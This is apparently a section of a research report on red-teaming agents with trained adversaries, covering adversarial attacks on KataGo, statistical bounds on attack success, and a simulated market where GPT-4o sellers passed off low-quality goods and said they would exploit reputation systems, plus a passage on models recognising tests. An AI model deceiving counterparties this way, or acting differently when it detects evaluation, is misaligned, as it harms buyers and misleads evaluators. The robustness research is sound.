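### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues turned the lower bound into an evaluation method called approximate best response. It trains a new adversary against each agent under test and reports how much the adversary wins.

The adversary combines a neural network with a tree search, which simulates possible continuations before each move. The search draws the target's moves from the target's own policy, whereas game programs that learn by self-play usually simulate an opponent that plays as they do. In card games, the search also uses the target's policy to calculate which hidden cards the target is likely to hold. The network then learns to predict the search's choices and the game's final result, which improves the next search.

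To check the method, Timbers and colleagues used simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. The game was two-player Texas hold'em with a restricted set of bets. The table also includes local best response, an older poker method that looks a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will always call. The figures are in big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) and are totals for both seats.

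| Target | True value | Approximate best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each of the two methods missed about a third of the true value against one target. In a game too large to solve, a tester who saw only the 1.61 could not have known it was too low. But all these figures are lower bounds, so a tester can run both methods and keep the higher result for each target. Here, that result would have been within about 1 percent of the true value for every target.

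The method learned to beat a copy of Timbers and colleagues' chess program saved after 50,000 training steps, but failed completely against copies saved after 100,000 or more. The program was still quite beatable, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues believe the adversary never found a first win to learn from against the later copies.

In the board game Go, the adversary found a way to win that relied on a scoring convention. Before counting the score, human players remove stones that are certain to be captured, but most computer versions of the game don't. Under the human convention, the target would have won.

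Exact calculation is much faster where it is possible. In Leduc poker, it took 30 millionths of a second, while approximate best response took 150 seconds.

### No losses in 300 episodes

Suppose an adversary fails to exploit the target in any of n independent episodes. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

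p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The limit is about 1 percent for 300 episodes and 14 percent for 20, the number that Wang, Politi and colleagues used to evaluate each finished attacker. Even a 1 percent rate can matter, because an agent that makes 10,000 deals a month could lose money on 100 of them.

The formula requires independent episodes. If 300 episodes cover only 12 prompt wordings and the target gives the same answer every time it sees a given wording, as Gemma 4 did in one of Foster's games, only 12 episodes are independent and the limit is 22 percent.

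The limit also applies only to the adversary that played. Training more adversaries adds assurance slowly. If ten separately trained adversaries all fail, as many as 26 percent of further training runs could still produce a successful one. That figure covers only runs that use the same method and budget.

### What happened in Go

Go, a zero-sum game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones, provides the best-documented example of a failed attack followed by a successful one. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, which means it examines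 roughly that many positions per move.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained their adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones as the adversary improved. Each version stayed fixed during this training. The weak versions gave the adversary early wins to learn from, which the chess adversary had lacked.

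The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so the upper limit on its success rate was 0.3 percent.

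A new adversary, trained against the defended version of KataGo, then won all 1,048 games against that version playing without search. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent until shortly before the capture.

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most games. The new adversary won 97.3 percent of games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits and 72 percent at 10 million visits. The second figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 percentage points either way. Amateur players could beat the adversary, which won by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than by being a stronger Go player overall. Ordinary matches between strong programs had not revealed this weakness.

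KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that arise in this attack. By May 2023, the adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each, with the same kind of access. The first defence was the developers' own training of KataGo on attack positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. The third was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

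| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Official KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| Official KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| The same program and adversary | 4% | 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The last adversary from the nine rounds of defence won 42 percent of its games against this program at 65,536 visits, so the other adversary's 4 percent does not establish that the defence worked, even when the program searched that much. The last adversary also beat three intermediate versions of the program that had seemed to resist their own adversaries. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training.

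Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People can easily learn to defend against all of them, but the programs learned to handle the examples they had seen without learning the general idea. A hardened negotiator might likewise learn to reject a false notice from an auditor and still accept one from a payment processor.

It is uncertain how far the Go results apply to other systems. Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to achieve robustness, because the programs are superhuman, the legal moves are few and the game is adversarial by nature. Unlike a Go program, a negotiator can refuse a deal, which can prevent a loss but can't secure a good price.

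### From a small game to a market

A weakness in a small game will cost money in a market only if the deployed agent still has it, a real counterparty can find it, and no other safeguard blocks the deal.

The Go attack met the first two conditions. A strong player on the research team learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public server. Other players used the same method to beat FineArt, a closed-source program. An attacker can therefore practice a method on an open system and then use it against a closed one.

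The evidence for economic agents is weaker because Wang, Politi and colleagues, Piche and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all set up their own targets, and no customer's money was at stake. Wang, Politi and colleagues describe their four games as a first step and suggest applying the method to web agents that could be tricked into transferring money or buying unnecessary services.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market closer to a real one, without training an adversary. In each of five simulations, ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds at prices the platform fixed.

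| Item | Cost to seller | Price | Worth to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

A seller could advertise a low-quality item as high quality. If the item sold, the seller made $6 instead of the $4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost $4. Buyers learned the true quality after buying and could leave a good or bad rating, which became public after a delay.

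Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans in each round. All of them said they would sell low-quality goods in a final round, 63 percent said they would take a new identity to erase bad ratings, and 43 percent said they would cheat at the start, before buyers knew them. The researchers conclude that the models exploit reputation systems without being told to.

These answers are weak evidence that the sellers had plans. Every question had two options, one of which described the exploit and often its profit. In the question about the final round, sellers were told to imagine that the market was about to close and their reputation would be deleted. In the question about new identities, they were told that they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not this was true.

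The sales records are better evidence than the models' answers of how often they cheated. About 46 of 357 sales per run, or 13 percent, were low-quality items advertised as high quality, which is far less cheating than the answers might suggest.

The sellers also cheated much less than a profit-maximising seller would have. Each seller had $18 per round for production, enough for four high-quality items or nine low-quality ones. Honest high-quality sales would have earned $16 per round, and selling nine low-quality items as high quality would have earned $54. The average seller earned about $12. Buyers bought everything on offer, so bad ratings did not reduce sellers' income. An adversary trained as a seller would very probably have discovered this, so the simulation shows a tendency to cheat but not how much a determined cheat could take.

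In a real market, buyers can avoid sellers with bad ratings, so a cheat has to build a good reputation first, as the trustee trained by Dezfouli and colleagues did. Some people do this. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback about sellers rose 44 percent before they left the site. They also cite a marketplace experiment in which language models sold to human buyers and misrepresented quality when only their reputation was at stake. So cheating once reputation stops mattering also happens outside small games, although the amounts lost in a small game don't predict the amounts lost in a market.

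### Targets that recognise a test

A language model may also behave differently because it detects that it is in an experiment. It could look weaker than it would be in real use, because false notices about scoring, such as those in the games of Wang, Politi and colleagues, are more believable in a test. It could also look stronger, if it trusts its opponent less than it would trust a regular supplier.

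A tester could measure the effect by writing two versions of the same game, one that reads like an experiment, with points and players, and one that reads like a normal purchase, with product records and an order history. An attack developed for one version may fail on the other simply because its wording no longer fits, so the tester should train a separate adversary on each.

### Which models the evidence covers

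The strongest target in the prompt search by Wang, Politi and colleagues was GPT-5.2, and Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against GPT-5.4. The learner-model and shaping experiments used older or much smaller models.

Only Foster tested models that were current in autumn 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Foster's opponent chose a single action from recorded replies and sent no messages. None of these studies shows how well the largest current models would resist an opponent trained to negotiate with them.

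An old attack's failure against a new model is weak evidence that the model is robust. KataGo's later networks beat the original adversary but lost to retrained ones, so a tester should repeat the search for attacks on each new model.

### What lower bounds are good for

Some findings don't depend on how close the adversary came to the best response. For example, a single sale below cost is enough to prove that an agent made a mistake, if it could have refused the sale.

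Lower bounds can also help rank fixes. If the same search, with the same budget and several training runs, takes 60 points from the original agent and 30 from each of two repaired versions, both repairs made that search less effective. Timbers and colleagues proposed a second measure, the amount of training an adversary needs, which may then distinguish the two repairs. Tseng and colleagues include the amount of computation needed to train a winning adversary among their definitions of robustness.

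In a market, the tester can compare the cost of an attack with its potential profit. The attack on GPT-5 nano cost about $300 in fees. If it earned an extra dollar per deal, it would recover its cost after 300 deals. A defence that raised the cost to $30,000 would deter an attacker who expected only 1,000 deals, even though the weakness remained.

Finally, successful attacks supply training data, as they did for KataGo and for the hardened bargaining agents. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. But the attacks are hard to find. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

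### Stronger assurance

To rule out large losses, a tester needs an upper bound on the agent's losses against every opponent, including those nobody has trained. A tester can sometimes get this bound by restricting the game until the best response can be calculated. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that methods for minimising exploitability typically don't scale to games with complex actions or many players, so the restrictions have to be severe.

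For example, a bargaining agent might see only the opponent's latest offer, a whole number from 0 to 100, and the number of turns left, up to ten, so it would face at most 1,010 different situations. With 101,000 sampled replies, 100 for each situation, the tester could estimate the agent's behavior in each one and calculate the best response to it by working backward from the last turn. The estimates would still need error margins, like Foster's oracle bounds. The agent could also discuss only price, which many businesses would not accept.

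The other way is to enforce limits outside the model, such as a software check that rejects every sale below cost. This prevents losses but doesn't ensure a good price. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer still took most of the surplus from a seller with this protection. A higher minimum price protects more of the surplus but loses some honest customers. If the item costs $40 and the minimum is $55, every sale earns at least $15, but the seller can't sell to anyone who would pay only $50.

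A price limit doesn't protect a buyer from false claims about quality. Lei and colleagues tested a remedy that let a seller back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer who received a low-quality item could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. False sales per run fell from 46 of 357 to 14 of 462, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

The deposit was optional, so a dishonest seller could leave it out. When the researchers told sellers that competitors were cutting prices, deposits made little difference. Sellers made 8.0 false sales per run with deposits and 9.8 without them. The platform fixed all prices, so this message could not have changed the sellers' actual profit margins.

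Making the deposit compulsory would close the obvious gap, but it would deter false claims only if buyers challenged them often enough. If buyers challenge a fraction p of false claims, a seller expects to earn 6 − 8p dollars from each false sale. This is less than the $4 from an honest sale once p is above one quarter, which is the threshold in Lei and colleagues' paper. But a seller can make nine low-quality items for about the same money as four high-quality ones. If the deposits don't come out of the production budget, cheating earns 9 × (6 − 8p) dollars per round, compared with $16 for honest sales, so honesty earns more only when buyers challenge more than about 53 percent of false claims.
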